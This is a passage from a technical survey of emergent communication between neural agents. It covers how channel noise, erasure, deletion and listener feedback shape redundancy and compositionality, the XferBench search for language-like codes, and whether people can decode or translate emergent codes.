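All these messages had exactly one symbol per feature. Kuciński and colleagues point out that in a more general setting, noise might favour error-correcting codes that are not compositional.

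Suppose a message about one of the 16 objects has four symbols, and the channel still alters each with probability 0.1. If the message names the colour twice and the shape twice, the listener still gets both features right only about 81% of the time, because it cannot tell which copy is right when two disagree. A better code sends the colour, the shape, and the object's row and column in the grid described earlier. Any two of these four facts identify the object, so the messages for two different objects always differ in at least three places. The listener can therefore correct any single altered symbol and gets both features right at least 94.8% of the time, but two of the four symbols now depend on both colour and shape.

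## Lost symbols, redundancy and message length

A channel can also lose symbols instead of replacing them. Coding theory predicts that speakers should then add redundancy, so that listeners can recover the message from the symbols that arrive. Two studies from 2025 tested this prediction and reached opposite conclusions, largely because they measured redundancy differently.

### Erasure and deletion

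An erasure channel puts a gap marker where the lost symbol was. A deletion channel removes the symbol, and the later symbols move up to fill its place. If the channel loses the second symbol of 1011, the listener receives 1?11 after an erasure and 111 after a deletion. After the erasure, the original could have been 1011 or 1111. After the deletion, it could also have been 0111, 1101 or 1110.

A speaker can protect a message by adding symbols that depend on the others. For example, it can add a fourth symbol to 101 so that the number of 1s is always even, which gives 1010. The listener can use this rule to fill in any single gap. If a symbol is deleted without leaving a gap, the listener can work out which symbol is missing but not where it belongs.

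Shannon's theory gives the minimum redundancy needed to protect a message from lost symbols. A binary channel that erases 20% of symbols has a capacity of 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 bits per symbol. Sending 20 bits therefore takes at least 20/0.8 = 25 symbols on average, five more than without noise. Fewer than 20 of the 25 arrive about 38% of the time, so short messages need a larger margin. A deletion channel with the same loss rate cannot have a higher capacity, because a listener on an erasure channel could always ignore the gap markers.

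### Photographs and missing symbols

Vital, Sardinha and Melo (2025), in *Implicit Repair with Reinforcement Learning in Emergent Communication*, trained a listener to pick the speaker's photograph from a set of between 16 and 1,024 candidates. Every message had ten symbols from an alphabet of 20. In the noisy version, the channel erased each symbol with a fixed probability of 25%, 50% or 75%, and the speaker could not observe which symbols were erased. Both agents learned by REINFORCE, with rewards based only on whether the listener chose correctly.

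These are the results with 4,096 candidates, a harder test than any in training. "Noise" here means that the channel erased half of the symbols.

| Candidates in training | Trained without noise, tested without | Trained with noise, tested without | Trained without noise, tested with | Trained with noise, tested with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 39% | 27% | 1% | 14% |
| 64 | 79% | 67% | 5% | 33% |
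| 256 | 94% | 91% | 6% | 54% |
| 1,024 | 97% | 97% | 6% | 68% |

Training with noise made the agents far better at coping with it. It also made them less accurate on intact messages when they had trained with few candidates, but not when they had trained with 1,024.

Vital and colleagues then masked a set number of symbols in each message. Agents trained with 50% noise were around 75% accurate with five symbols missing, about the same as agents trained without noise with only one missing. The researchers conclude that the agents trained with noise had learned to send redundant messages. They call this implicit repair, because the speaker prevents a misunderstanding instead of correcting it afterwards.

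However, the listeners trained without noise had never encountered a gap marker, so some of their errors may be due to the unfamiliar marker rather than to a lack of redundancy in the messages. Training a new listener on messages with gaps, from a speaker that had trained without gaps, would separate the two explanations. The robustness was also specific to lost symbols, as the agents trained on a noisy channel had no advantage when the researchers added random noise to the images instead.

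### Shorter messages with no added redundancy

Klamra, Keur and Alhama (2025), in *Noise May Drown Out Words but Foster Compositionality*, tested erasure and deletion. Their listener chose among five candidates, and the speaker could end its message early. They varied the maximum message length from two to five symbols, drawn from an alphabet of ten, and the loss rate between 0% and 30%. They ran every combination 20 times on two kinds of input: lists of attributes for 503 everyday concepts, and pictures of objects that varied in shape, colour and position.

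They measured redundancy as the share of a message's possible entropy that the speaker leaves unused:

R = 1 − H(M)/H_max(M)

Here H_max is the highest entropy that messages of those lengths could have. In the earlier example, a speaker that uses 25 binary symbols to send 20 bits has a redundancy of 1 − 20/25 = 0.2.

On this measure, noise usually left the redundancy of the speaker's messages unchanged or reduced it. The results were similar without the small length penalty used in training, so the penalty was not responsible. Accuracy fell as noise increased in nearly all settings.

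Some noise levels made messages more compositional, as measured by topographic similarity, but the effect depended on the input. Moderate erasure raised the score for attribute lists and had no clear effect for pictures. Deletion had almost no effect for attribute lists, but medium and high deletion rates raised the score for pictures.

The result for pictures may partly reflect missing information, since a code can score higher by omitting a feature, as in the experiments with altered symbols. At higher noise levels, the agents often relied more on an object's position and less on its shape or colour. The training objective also gave partial credit for choosing an object similar to the target. In preliminary runs without this credit, compositional codes rarely emerged, so noise alone was probably not enough to produce them.

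### Two meanings of redundancy

| | Vital and colleagues | Klamra and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates in training | 16 to 1,024 photographs | 5 concepts or pictures |
| Noise | Erasure, 25% to 75% | Erasure or deletion, up to 30% |
| Message length | Always 10 symbols | Up to 2, 3, 4 or 5 symbols |
| Training | REINFORCE, reward only for the right choice | Gumbel-Softmax, partial credit for similar objects |
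| Evidence of redundancy | Accuracy with symbols missing | Unused entropy |

In line with the other study of missing symbols, Klamra and colleagues found that, in most settings, agents trained with noise lost less accuracy when the researchers disrupted their messages. They attribute this to compositionality or other features of the code rather than redundancy.

The disagreement most likely comes from the definitions, because a listener can often identify an object despite losing a symbol, even when the code has no redundancy in the entropy sense. Suppose two symbols identify one of 16 objects, and each of the 16 possible messages names a different object. If all objects are equally common, the code's redundancy is zero. If the channel erases one symbol, the remaining symbol fits four objects. When the listener has to pick the target from a set that also contains four random distractors,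 it can choose correctly 65% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing. A compositional code and a random one give the same figure, so robustness in such a game is not good evidence of compositionality either.

The photograph game had even more spare capacity. Ten symbols from an alphabet of 20 can carry 43 bits, but giving each of about a million photographs its own message takes only 20. By the entropy measure, such a code would have a redundancy of at least 0.54 with or without noise. Even if the speaker assigned the messages at random, any five symbols would distinguish the target from all 4,095 distractors more than 99% of the time. Noise may therefore have led the agents to use spare capacity that was already there.

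The entropy measure also has a weakness, which is that it counts random variation between messages as information. In tests, Klamra and colleagues had the speaker draw each symbol at random from its learned probabilities, so the same object could get different messages. If a speaker chose at random among four messages for each object, this would add 2 bits of entropy and lower the measured redundancy, but tell the listener nothing more about the object. Something similar may have happened with deletion and attribute lists, where messages became longer and their entropy rose as noise increased, but they carried less information about the target. A measure based on information about the target would count those messages as more redundant, which would bring the result closer to that of Vital and colleagues.

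The small number of possible messages could also explain part of the difference. Two symbols allow only about 100 messages for the 402 concepts used in training, so the speaker had no spare messages to use for redundancy. But five symbols allow tens of thousands, and noise did not clearly raise redundancy in that case either. Noise strength is a less likely explanation, because agents trained with 25% erasure in the photograph game were about as robust as those trained with 50% or 75%. Calculating both measures for the same messages would be the most direct way to resolve the disagreement.

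### Noise in the speaker, the channel or the listener

Redundancy tends to lengthen messages, whereas under the law of abbreviation common inputs have short ones. Ueda and Washio asked whether noise in the agents' memory, rather than in the channel, could produce the law. They reasoned that people hold words in a short-term store before speaking, and that this store may decay or suffer interference. A speaker with an unreliable memory might therefore do better with short messages.

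They added random numbers to the speaker's or listener's memory state at every step, or had the channel replace 1%, 5% or 10% of symbols. None of this noise produced the law of abbreviation, although strong noise in the speaker stopped common inputs from getting longer messages than rare ones.

Ueda and Washio replaced one symbol at a time, as in the LazImpa study, to find out which positions carried information. Noise in the speaker moved information towards the start of the message, before errors had built up in the speaker's memory. Noise in the listener made the first symbol matter less, presumably because the listener was more likely to forget it. This had little effect on message length, since most of the useful symbols already came late.

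Channel noise made each symbol less essential throughout the message, which Ueda and Washio interpret as greater redundancy. This supports the result from the photograph game and avoids its problem with unfamiliar gap markers, because symbols were replaced with other ordinary symbols. But the test still measures how well the listener copes with altered messages, and listeners trained with channel noise had practised on them.

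Noise also made training much less reliable. Without noise, 11 of 16 runs succeeded, compared with 9 of 16 at 1% channel noise and 7 of 32 at 10%. The researchers could not train agents stably with several kinds of noise at once.

### When the listener can reply

A speaker has to add redundancy in advance only if it cannot find out what the listener missed. Nikolaus (2024), in *Emergent Communication with Conversational Repair*, let the listener send one bit back after each symbol to ask for clarification (explicit repair). In the main game, the speaker described one of 256 objects in ten binary symbols, and the listener chose between that object and one distractor. The channel erased between 0% and 90% of the speaker's symbols but never the listener's replies.

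Both kinds of pair were almost perfect without noise. When the channel erased symbols, pairs with feedback were more accurate on new objects at every noise level tested, and their advantage was largest at 70% erasure. Feedback also helped when the channel replaced symbols instead of erasing them, and when the agents described objects in photographs of everyday scenes.

However, the codes that emerged with feedback had lower topographic similarity. Nikolaus suggests that the two agents build up meaning together, so messages depend more on context. The listener's replies support this explanation. In the pair he analysed in detail, the replies had almost no correlation with whether the last symbol had been lost. Early in a message, they tended to repeat the symbol the listener had just received, and they also reflected the attributes of the two candidates.

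The speaker cannot see the distractor, so the listener's replies would help it choose which attributes to describe. Each object had four attributes with four possible values each, so a full description takes 8 bits, but giving the value of one attribute takes only 2. If the candidates differ in colour, the listener needs to know only the colour. A speaker that adapts to the listener's replies may then describe the same object differently in different games, which lowers topographic similarity even if each message makes sense in context.

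When Nikolaus added a training term that encouraged the listener to report only missing symbols, the pairs did better than those without feedback but worse than those free to develop their own replies. A designer who allows only requests for repetition may therefore lose most of the benefit of a reply channel.

At 70% erasure, pairs with 10 symbols and feedback even did better than pairs with 20 symbols and no feedback. On average, only three of the 10 symbols arrived, compared with six of the 20, so feedback must have helped the agents make better use of the symbols that got through. But the comparison favours feedback, because the replies were extra messages on a perfect channel. In the main game, the advantage shrank when messages were very long, probably because the speaker could repeat itself.

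In *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, agents that received an echo of their own messages learned to detect when the echo differed from what they had intended to send.

### Noise and word order

Noise might also affect word order. Human languages tend to keep grammatically linked words, such as a verb and its subject, close together; the distance between them is called dependency length. If listeners sometimes miss words, keeping linked words close might help them infer the missing ones from context. In addition to their experiments with an impatient listener, Zhang and colleagues tested this by masking 10% of words. Their sentences had nine words, so about 39% of sentences would arrive intact.

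In the first experiment, either noun could have a long modifying phrase, so a speaker could keep dependencies short only by varying its word order. But most speakers settled on one fixed order, with or without noise.

In the second, the same noun always had the long phrase, so a fixed order could also keep dependencies short. Here agents showed the preference described earlier for putting the shorter phrase first, which keeps dependencies short only in verb-first languages. Noise increased the share of sentences with short dependencies by about 6 percentage points in both kinds of language. Zhang and colleagues say noise tends to strengthen the short-first preference, but in their figures, noise alone did so only in verb-first languages. In verb-final ones, it slightly weakened the preference without reversing it. Noise had no notable effect on GRU agents in the verb-first language.

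The impatient listener had a much larger effect. It increased the share of sentences with short dependencies by 35 percentage points in verb-first languages and 48 in verb-final ones. Adding noise made no clear difference to either figure.

The noise may have had so little effect because it was equally likely to delete a word in any position. Moving two linked words closer together therefore did not make either more likely to arrive. Noise that builds up in an agent's memory, as in Ueda and Washio's experiments, would give agents more reason to keep linked words close, because the listener would have to remember the first word for less time before the second arrived.

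## A search for the settings that give language-like statistics

Most of the experiments so far varied one or two limits and measured the effect on a property such as message length or topographic similarity. In *Searching for the Most Human-like Emergent Language*, Boldt and Mortensen (2025) varied ten settings of an ordinary discrimination game together and searched for the combination whose code came closest to human language on a single score. The best codes used around 1,000 different symbols, far more than most emergent codes.

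### Scoring a code by what a language model learns from it

The score comes from *XferBench* (Boldt and Mortensen, 2024), a benchmark that measures how well a code prepares a language model to learn human languages. It has five steps:

1. Create a small language model with about 65 million random parameters and the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model.
2. Train it to predict the next symbol in 15 million symbols of the emergent code, repeating the messages if there are too few.
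3. Reset the layers that represent individual symbols, so that the model keeps only what it has learned about sequences in general.
4. Train a copy of the model on 2 million tokens (words or parts of words) of Wikipedia text in each of ten languages, including Basque, Japanese and Urdu.
5. Measure each copy's average error on new text in its language, and average the ten results.

The error is the cross-entropy, −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct next token, so lower scores are better. In the first tests, scores ran from about 5.2 to 5.5, which correspond to typical probabilities of 1 in 180 and 1 in 240. Human languages scored best. Most emergent codes did about as well as artificial strings of nested brackets, and training first on random symbols gave worse scores than skipping that stage. The scores also predicted how well a model would learn to translate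 English into French, with correlations between 0.75 and 0.84 in absolute value.

XferBench uses only the messages, so it can compare codes from very different games, but it cannot detect whether the symbols mean anything. Boldt and Mortensen point out that a perfectly compositional code might score badly. If all attribute values are equally common and each has its own symbol, the symbols are equally common too, as they are in random text.

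The method builds on *Linking Emergent and Natural Languages via Corpus Transfer*, in which Yao, Yu and colleagues (2022) found almost no correlation between a code's topographic similarity and its value as training data (0.03 for Romanian and 0.003 for Hebrew). They also tested whether symbol order matters. The figures below are perplexities (e raised to the power of the average error), so lower is again better.

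| First stage of training | Romanian | Hebrew |
|---|---|---|
| None | 265 | 446 |
| Emergent code | 198 | 375 |
| Emergent code, symbols shuffled within each message | 211 | 383 |
| Messages from an untrained speaker | 313 | 575 |

Shuffling removed only a fifth of the benefit for Romanian and a ninth for Hebrew. So most of the model's gain from this code came from which symbols occurred together and how often, not from anything like grammar.

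Training on data unrelated to language can help as well. In *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning*, Veitsman, Mayer Martins and colleagues (2026) trained models on piano music, artificial grammars or the patterns of cellular automata (rows of cells that change by simple rules) before training them on English, Dutch and Chinese. All three lowered the models' error in predicting text, but none consistently improved their results on tests of linguistic skill. The study did not include emergent codes, but it is a good reason to read an XferBench score narrowly, as a measure of how well a code prepares a model to predict text.

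### Four rounds of search

In this simple game, the objects were lists of attribute values, all equally likely. Both agents were GRUs trained with Gumbel-Softmax. Because of a coding mistake, the agents received each value as a plain number instead of a one-hot vector, but this did not seem to make the game harder.

Testing every combination of just three values for each of the ten settings would have taken about 59,000 runs. Boldt and Mortensen therefore used an algorithm that sorts the combinations tried so far into good and bad ones, then picks a new combination that resembles the good ones more than the bad ones. To save time, they scored each code on Danish alone, and this score predicts more than 95% of the variation in the full score. Between rounds, they narrowed a setting's range if the best scores clustered in the middle and extended it if scores were still improving at the edge.

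| Setting | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of runs | 578 | 171 | 140 | 282 | – |
| Alphabet size | 10–20,000 | 300–30,000 | 300–30,000 | 500–30,000 | 9,721 |
| Maximum message length | 1–40 | 1–40 | 1–40 | 1–40 | 16 |
| Attributes per object | 3–7 | 5–10 | 5–10 | 6–20 | 11 |
| Values per attribute | 3–7 | 5–10 | 5–10 | 6 | 6 |
| Distractors | 1–127 | 1–127 | 1–127 | 23 | 23 |
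| Hidden units per layer | 8–128 | 64–512 | 64–512 | 256 | 256 |
| Training inputs, in thousands | 512 | 512 | 512–5,120 | 512–5,120 | 1,756 |

The game in the best run had 6¹¹ (about 363 million) possible objects, and the agents trained on fewer than 0.5% of them, so memorising a separate name for each object would have helped little.

### Better than Hindi

Boldt and Mortensen ran the full benchmark on the three best codes from the last round. All three scored better than three of the strongest earlier codes, including the previous best, which came from Yao and colleagues' game with photographs. They also scored better than Hindi, but much worse than Mandarin, French and Arabic.

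The Hindi result deserves little weight because Hindi is an outlier among the human languages, apparently for a technical reason. XferBench builds its tokens from bytes, the units in which computers store text. The same passage took 470,000 tokens in Mandarin, 900,000 in French and 2.1 million in Hindi. The first stage uses 15 million tokens of each language, so the model trains on less than half as much Hindi text as French.

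In an informal follow-up, the researchers built the tokens from characters instead. The passage then took a similar number of tokens in each language, and the three scores were almost identical because Mandarin and French fell to Hindi's level. French took 900,000 tokens under both schemes, so the number of tokens cannot explain its worse score. The way the text is divided evidently affects the score in some other way too.

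### A much wider channel than usual

As a rule of thumb, Boldt and Mortensen recommend an alphabet of 10,000 symbols, messages of 20 symbols, embedding layers of 128 units to represent the symbols, and hidden layers of 256 units. They suggest making inputs as varied as possible, for example with 12 attributes of six values each, which gives about 2.2 billion objects (the paper says 2 trillion). They also advise training until success stops improving, rather than to a fixed threshold, and tuning the learning rate, which affected the score more than any other setting. Finally, they recommend two-layer LSTMs, because a follow-up experiment found that LSTMs clearly outperformed the GRUs used in the main search.

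The speakers with the best codes used only about a tenth of their alphabets, but even 1,000 symbols is unusual. *ELCC* contains 73 sets of messages from seven published systems. Half of them have 10 or fewer different symbols, three-quarters have 20 or fewer, and none has more than 902. In the more recent *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication*, each message in the main experiments was one symbol from an alphabet of 100, and between 4 and 36 symbols made up 95% of what the agents sent. The paper acknowledges that fixing the alphabet's size in advance, as is common, may affect the results.

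The recommended channel is also far wider than the game requires. Twenty symbols from an alphabet of 10,000 can carry 266 bits, while identifying one of 2.2 billion objects takes 31 bits and picking one of 24 candidates takes fewer than 5. This recommendation is the opposite of the advice to force a compositional code by giving the speaker few messages to choose from. The two recommendations have different aims, and a designer may not be able to achieve both.

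A large vocabulary may also make a code harder to pass on. In the study with an alphabet of 100, a newcomer needed about 10,000 rounds to learn the least uniform codes and fewer than 5,000 to learn the most uniform ones. The researchers attribute this partly to the more uniform codes having fewer symbols.

Every run changed many settings at once, so the search is better evidence that the recommended combination works than that each part of it is necessary. The evidence is stronger for larger alphabets and longer messages, which Yao and colleagues had varied separately. Transfer improved as the alphabet grew from 1,000 to 10,000 symbols and as the maximum length rose from 5 to 25.

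### What entropy can and cannot predict

Small alphabets probably score badly partly because they limit symbol entropy, which is calculated from the frequencies of individual symbols rather than whole messages. It is at most 3.3 bits for 10 symbols and 10 bits for 1,000. The human texts in the benchmark have about 11 bits per token, except for Hindi, which has about 7. The median in *ELCC* is 2.8 bits. Its worst-scoring code came from a navigation game and mostly repeated the same two symbols, yet the agents succeeded more than 90% of the time.

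Boldt and Mortensen studied this relation in 411 games with randomly chosen settings, because a search that favours good settings would bias the result. Symbol entropy and the XferBench score had a correlation of −0.57, so higher entropy tended to go with lower error. Codes with low entropy always scored poorly, but so did some codes with high entropy. The level of entropy therefore seems to limit how good the score can be, though Boldt and Mortensen have not proved that the limit is strict. They suggest that a model needs a certain amount of information in its first stage of training to become good at predicting anything else.

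High entropy is not enough to make messages useful as preparation. In the experiment by Yao and colleagues, the untrained speaker's random messages had more than twice the symbol entropy of the trained speaker's, but preparing with them gave worse results than no preparation.

Entropy takes seconds to calculate and an XferBench score takes most of an hour, so Boldt and Mortensen also tried searching for high entropy directly. The three codes with the highest entropy scored about as well as the best earlier code, but clearly worse than those from the main search. Boldt and Mortensen suggest that searching for high entropy may raise it in unhelpful ways. The comparison was not quite even, since the networks in this search had only 32 hidden units per layer instead of 256. As a compromise, they propose using entropy to discard unpromising runs and running the full benchmark only on the rest.

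The paper's abstract presents these results as support for earlier findings, such as those of Kharitonov and colleagues, that agents minimise entropy, but Boldt and Mortensen are more cautious in an appendix. In the random runs, pairs that succeeded more often tended to have higher symbol entropy (a correlation of 0.57). However, many pairs had far more entropy than others that did equally well, and Boldt and Mortensen decline to call this strict minimisation.

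The results do not directly contradict the earlier ones, because Kharitonov and colleagues measured the entropy of whole messages, not of individual symbols. Suppose a speaker has only two messages, equally common, each made of 20 different symbols, and the two messages share no symbols. The message entropy is 1 bit, but the symbol entropy is log₂ 40, or 5.3 bits. A speaker can therefore convey little information and still have fairly high symbol entropy.

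Boldt and Mortensen do see a different kind of economy, in that emergent codes and human languages mostly had little more entropy than the lowest-entropy codes with the same XferBench score. Artificial languages, such as random words or nested brackets, often had much more. The agents' training objective included neither entropy nor XferBench score, so the pattern must have some other source, which the researchers leave to future theory.

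### Full-length messages and no rare words

Speakers could end a message early, but in the search every message ended up at the maximum length. As in the 2019 game, nothing in the training objective penalised length. Because all messages were equally long, the codes that scored closest to human language could not follow the law of abbreviation at the level of messages.

The emergent codes did not follow Zipf's rank-frequency law either. On a plot of log frequency against log rank, human words fall roughly on a straight line, with a long tail of rare words. The emergent codes had many symbols of similar frequency, then a sudden drop to almost zero. Boldt and Mortensen consider this unsurprising, since all the objects the agents described were equally likely.

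More realistic inputs might produce a long tail, but that may not improve the score. Veitsman and colleagues trained models on two versions of the same artificial grammar, one whose word frequencies followed Zipf's law and one whose words were equally common. Both versions prepared the models equally well for human language. The researchers reset the layer that represents individual words before training the models on human language, as XferBench does, which may be why the more realistic frequencies didn't help.

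## Whether people can read codes with language-like statistics

A code can score well on XferBench even if no person understands a single symbol. *The Grammar of Emergent Languages* (2020) states flatly that people cannot interpret the languages neural agents develop. Whether that is too pessimistic depends on what "interpret" means. Discussions of emergent codes often run together four claims, which need different evidence:

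| Claim | Evidence needed | How the evidence can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The code has language-like statistics | The messages and, for the law of abbreviation, the frequencies of the inputs | A meaningless process such as random typing can produce the same pattern |
| An analyst who has the inputs can decode it | Correct predictions for messages left out of the analysis | Anyone with a complete record of inputs and messages can look up the answers |
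| It translates into a human language | Translations that fit their own inputs better than they fit other inputs | A fluent translation can contain invented details |
| A person can learn or use it | People who correctly interpret or produce messages they have not studied | Labels in a human language may do the work |

### Efficient codes that are hard to read

The optimal code for the 1,000 unrelated inputs of the 2019 game follows the law of abbreviation perfectly, but it would still do so if any two inputs with equally long messages swapped them. With 40 symbols, a message's length conveys about 1.4 of the 7.5 bits needed to identify an input, and a reader needs the code's dictionary for the rest. Learning half the entries would not help with the other half, because the inputs have nothing in common. LazImpa's messages also named unrelated inputs, though their average length almost exactly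 matches that of common human words.

Efficiency can make a code harder to read. Suppose four inputs have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, and their messages are 0, 10, 110 and 111. The average length is 1.75 binary digits. This equals the entropy of the inputs, so no code that a reader can split into separate messages has a shorter average. In a long run of these messages, each digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever came before it. If a digit were even partly predictable, it would carry less than one bit, and a shorter code would be possible.

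A near-optimal compressed file therefore looks like a series of coin flips. Someone without the table has no common sequences or visible boundaries to start from. Even with the table, one misread digit can corrupt more than one input. If a reader mistakes the first digit of 0 10 110 for a 1, the message becomes 110 110, and one wrong input replaces the first two with no sign of an error. Human text has enough redundancy for readers to notice and repair many such mistakes. Random symbols did badly on XferBench, so a code this efficient would probably not look much like a language on that measure either.

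### Agents that communicate about noise

Agents may describe photographs in ways that people would not recognise, even though people can see the same photographs. In *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016) designed a game in which two agents see two photographs of different kinds of object. The speaker knows which is the target and sends the listener a single symbol. In a second version, the listener sees different photographs of the same two kinds of object, for example another beaver and another bayonet. This should encourage the agents to name the objects, because they cannot rely on details of a particular photograph.

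*How agents see things* (Bouchacourt and Baroni, 2018) repeated both versions with 463 kinds of object and 100 symbols. The agents received each photograph as 4,096 numbers from an image-recognition network. After training, the researchers replaced these with random numbers, which depict nothing. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

| Training game | Tested on the same photographs | Tested on different photographs | Tested on random numbers |
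|---|---|---|---|
| Same photographs | 100% | 72% | 95% |
| Different photographs | 98% | 83% | 87% |

These figures are for the best run of each version. In the second version, only 19 of 100 runs succeeded, compared with 96 in the first.

Success on noise shows that the code can work without objects, but the agents might still have named objects when the images contained them. Bouchacourt and Baroni therefore measured how similar each agent's internal representations of different photographs were. In the first version, the two agents' similarity scores had a correlation of 0.98 with each other but only 0.33 with those of the original input. Two photographs of avocados had a similarity of 0.82 in the input but −0.27 in the speaker's representations. For photographs of a cabin in a field and a telephone, the similarity was 0.02 in the input and 0.94 in the speaker's representations.

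The agents also seem to have used symbols to compare the two inputs. When the researchers swapped the target in a pair of noise inputs, the speaker's preferred symbol changed more than 99% of the time. A symbol might mean "the darker one", which could apply to a beaver in one round and a bayonet in the next. A dictionary matching symbols to objects would then fail, but a person who saw both pictures might learn the rule if it concerned something visible.

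The second version gives some evidence of broader meaning. To reach 83%, the agents must have used features that different photographs of the same kind of object share. Photographs from the same wider class, such as mammals or furniture, also became slightly more similar in the speaker's representation. But photographs of the same kind of object became less similar, so the agents do not seem to have developed names for objects.

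More candidates do not guarantee readable messages. *The emergence of visual semantics through communication games* (2021) points out that agents choosing among 128 photographs could still send arbitrary messages based on low-level details, perhaps even individual pixels. Analysts found some order, however, in the messages from Havrylov and Titov's game of this kind. In an example reproduced by Bailey and colleagues, symbol 5747 at the start of a message indicated an animal, and 5747 5747 7125 indicated a particular type of bear. Bailey and colleagues found 20 studies that used this kind of visual inspection, which they call speculative and compare to a linguist's fieldwork on an unknown language. An analyst who looks through thousands of messages for clear patterns will probably find a few, so predictions for new messages are a better test.

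### A dictionary can miss half the information

*Learning a non-linguistic code for inferred rules from reward* (Capone, 2026) tested whether a rule could be identified from an agent's message alone. The speaker saw a few examples of a rule for transforming a grid and sent eight symbols from an alphabet of 32. The listener had to apply the rule to a new grid. Capone fitted two decoders on half of the messages and tested them on the other half. One matched only messages identical to those in the first half, while the other found the known message that differed in the fewest positions. There were 239 families of rules, so guessing would be correct 0.4% of the time.

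| How the speaker learned | Exact match | Nearest match |
|---|---|---|
| From reward alone | 9% | 9% |
| From the listener's error gradients | 22% | 42% |

The speaker trained on reward used about 50 messages for all 239 families. It usually gave a family the same message, but many families shared one. The speaker trained with gradients rarely repeated a message exactly but used similar messages for the same family. An analyst who only compiled a dictionary would have identified about half as many rules as one who also considered near matches. The reward-trained speaker's code looked more like a fixed vocabulary but was less informative.

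### Translation into English

An analyst's decoder names a rule or object, whereas a translation has to express the whole message in another language. Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025) attempted this in *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, without any examples of messages paired with English sentences. Their agents played a discrimination game with ten photographs per round, using six-symbol messages from an alphabet of 64. A translation model pretrained on English then learned from two separate collections, one of the agents' messages and one of English photo captions, partly by translating back and forth between the two languages.

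Levy and colleagues judged each translation against five human captions for the speaker's photograph and kept the best score. BLEU scores a translation from 0 to 100 based on the words and short phrases it shares with a caption. The CLIP score comes from a model that compares text with the photograph.

| Source of the text | BLEU | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|
| Game with other photographs of the same kind of object | 7.41 | 0.180 |
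| Game with objects from the same broad group | 6.08 | 0.176 |
| Game with random photographs | 6.85 | 0.183 |
| Game with one photograph from each of nine other categories | 9.21 | 0.191 |
| Untrained agents | 0.07 | 0.151 |
| Human captions | – | 0.29 |

The best translations had CLIP scores about three-tenths of the way from meaningless messages to human captions. The standard errors were about 0.02, so the differences between the four games are not reliable on this measure. The translations often captured the main subject but sometimes added things that were not in the photograph, such as "and a mouse" at the end of an otherwise sensible description. A reader without the photograph could not tell which details came from the message. Levy and colleagues suspect that the model was padding its sentences to the usual length of a caption.

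The BLEU scores are harder to interpret. Translations of the untrained agents' messages barely resembled captions, so they set a very low baseline. A translator that ignored the message and wrote a typical caption would share some phrases with real captions by chance. Scoring each translation against the captions for a different photograph would measure how much of the score comes from such phrases. Levy and colleagues propose another useful check, translating a message into English and back and having the original listener judge how much of its meaning survived.

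People may be able to read a text even if its translation gets a low BLEU score. The same method scored only 5.65 when it translated real Chinese captions, partly because it had captions for only about 30,000 images in that test.

A translator for one code would also not work for the next. Levy and colleagues trained agents from several random starts and found that photographs that translated well from one code were no more likely to translate well from another. They conclude that each run develops its own protocol. A person who had learned to read one pair of agents' code might therefore have to start again after every retraining.

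### Whether regular codes are easier to learn

Regular structure should still help a reader, because a few rules can replace a long dictionary. Galke and Raviv describe a large experiment in which adults learned artificial languages faster and more accurately when the languages were more compositional. They also described new meanings better, and people who had never met produced similar descriptions. Galke, Ram and Raviv repeated the study with small recurrent networks and GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, and found that structure helped these learners too (*What Makes a Language Easy to Deep-Learn?*, 2023).

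Gilberti and colleagues tested which kinds of regularity matter by building artificial languages and counting how many passes through the data a new network needed before it could reconstruct more than 99% of the inputs.

| How the language forms its messages | Passes needed |
|---|---|
| Parts of equal length, joined end to end | 4.9 |
| Parts of equal length, interleaved | 4.9 |
| Parts of varying length | 10.0 |
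| One part for a combination of attribute values | 29.1 |
| Random messages | More than 100 |

This strongly supports the case for regularity, but not for short messages. The law of abbreviation requires some forms to be shorter than others, and varying the length of the parts doubled the networks' learning time. The networks also learned interleaved parts as quickly as continuous ones, although standard methods for finding words failed on the interleaved language. People may well differ from networks on both points.

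Bailey and colleagues cite work by Korbak and colleagues in which a highly entangled language, whose messages a learner has to memorise whole, did as well as a compositional one in learning speed and generalisation. Galke, Ram and Raviv (2022), in *Emergent Communication for Understanding Human Language Evolution*, accept that networks learn compositional codes more easily, but note that networks, unlike people, can generalise well without them.

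Capone's codes had low topographic similarity, and the message for a two-step rule contained the usual message for one of the steps only 2% to 4% of the time. New listener networks still learned the codes well enough to produce the right grid 11% to 15% of the time on three-step rules absent from training, compared with 16% to 19% for the original listeners and 0.4% when Capone shuffled the messages. A new network's success in learning a code is therefore weak evidence that a person could learn it.

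A code can also be easy to learn because it conveys little. Capone reanalysed an experiment by Kirby, Cornish and Smith in which people learned an artificial language for 27 meanings, each from the previous person's output. Within ten generations, the number of words had fallen from 27 to between two and five. When the experimenters removed words with more than one meaning from what each person studied, about 16 words survived. Compositional structure is useful to a reader only if the code also distinguishes between meanings.

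The translation study found no simple advantage for compositional codes. Codes translated better when whole messages corresponded closely to concepts, but worse when each symbol or position stood for a single attribute. Levy and colleagues suggest that the latter messages are harder to translate because they contain more detail. These correlations are only suggestive because they rest on 12 translated codes, three per game.

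How easily people can read a code may depend as much on what the parts of its messages mean as on how regular they are. If an emergent code divides colours in nearly the same places as English, an English speaker only has to learn new labels for familiar categories. Otherwise, they have to learn the categories as well.

### Verb endings in emergent codes

A study of inflection, the changes a word undergoes to mark things such as tense and person, used the artificial languages of Gilberti and colleagues as reference points. In the main version, agents had to communicate one of 42 verb roots and two grammatical attributes, one with two possible values and the other with three. Their messages were nine symbols long and used an alphabet of eight. Eight symbols were too few to give each root its own, so the agents had to build names from symbols that mean nothing alone, as people build words from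 sounds.

The resulting codes had an average topographic similarity of 0.25, and only one, at 0.51, fell within the range of the Spanish and Arabic verb forms used for comparison. But the codes tended to merge the same kinds of attributes as human languages do. The Spanish ending *-amos* marks first person, plural and present tense together, but languages seldom merge a root with its grammar, as English does in "went". In six of eight emergent codes, the two grammatical attributes were also the pair most likely to merge.

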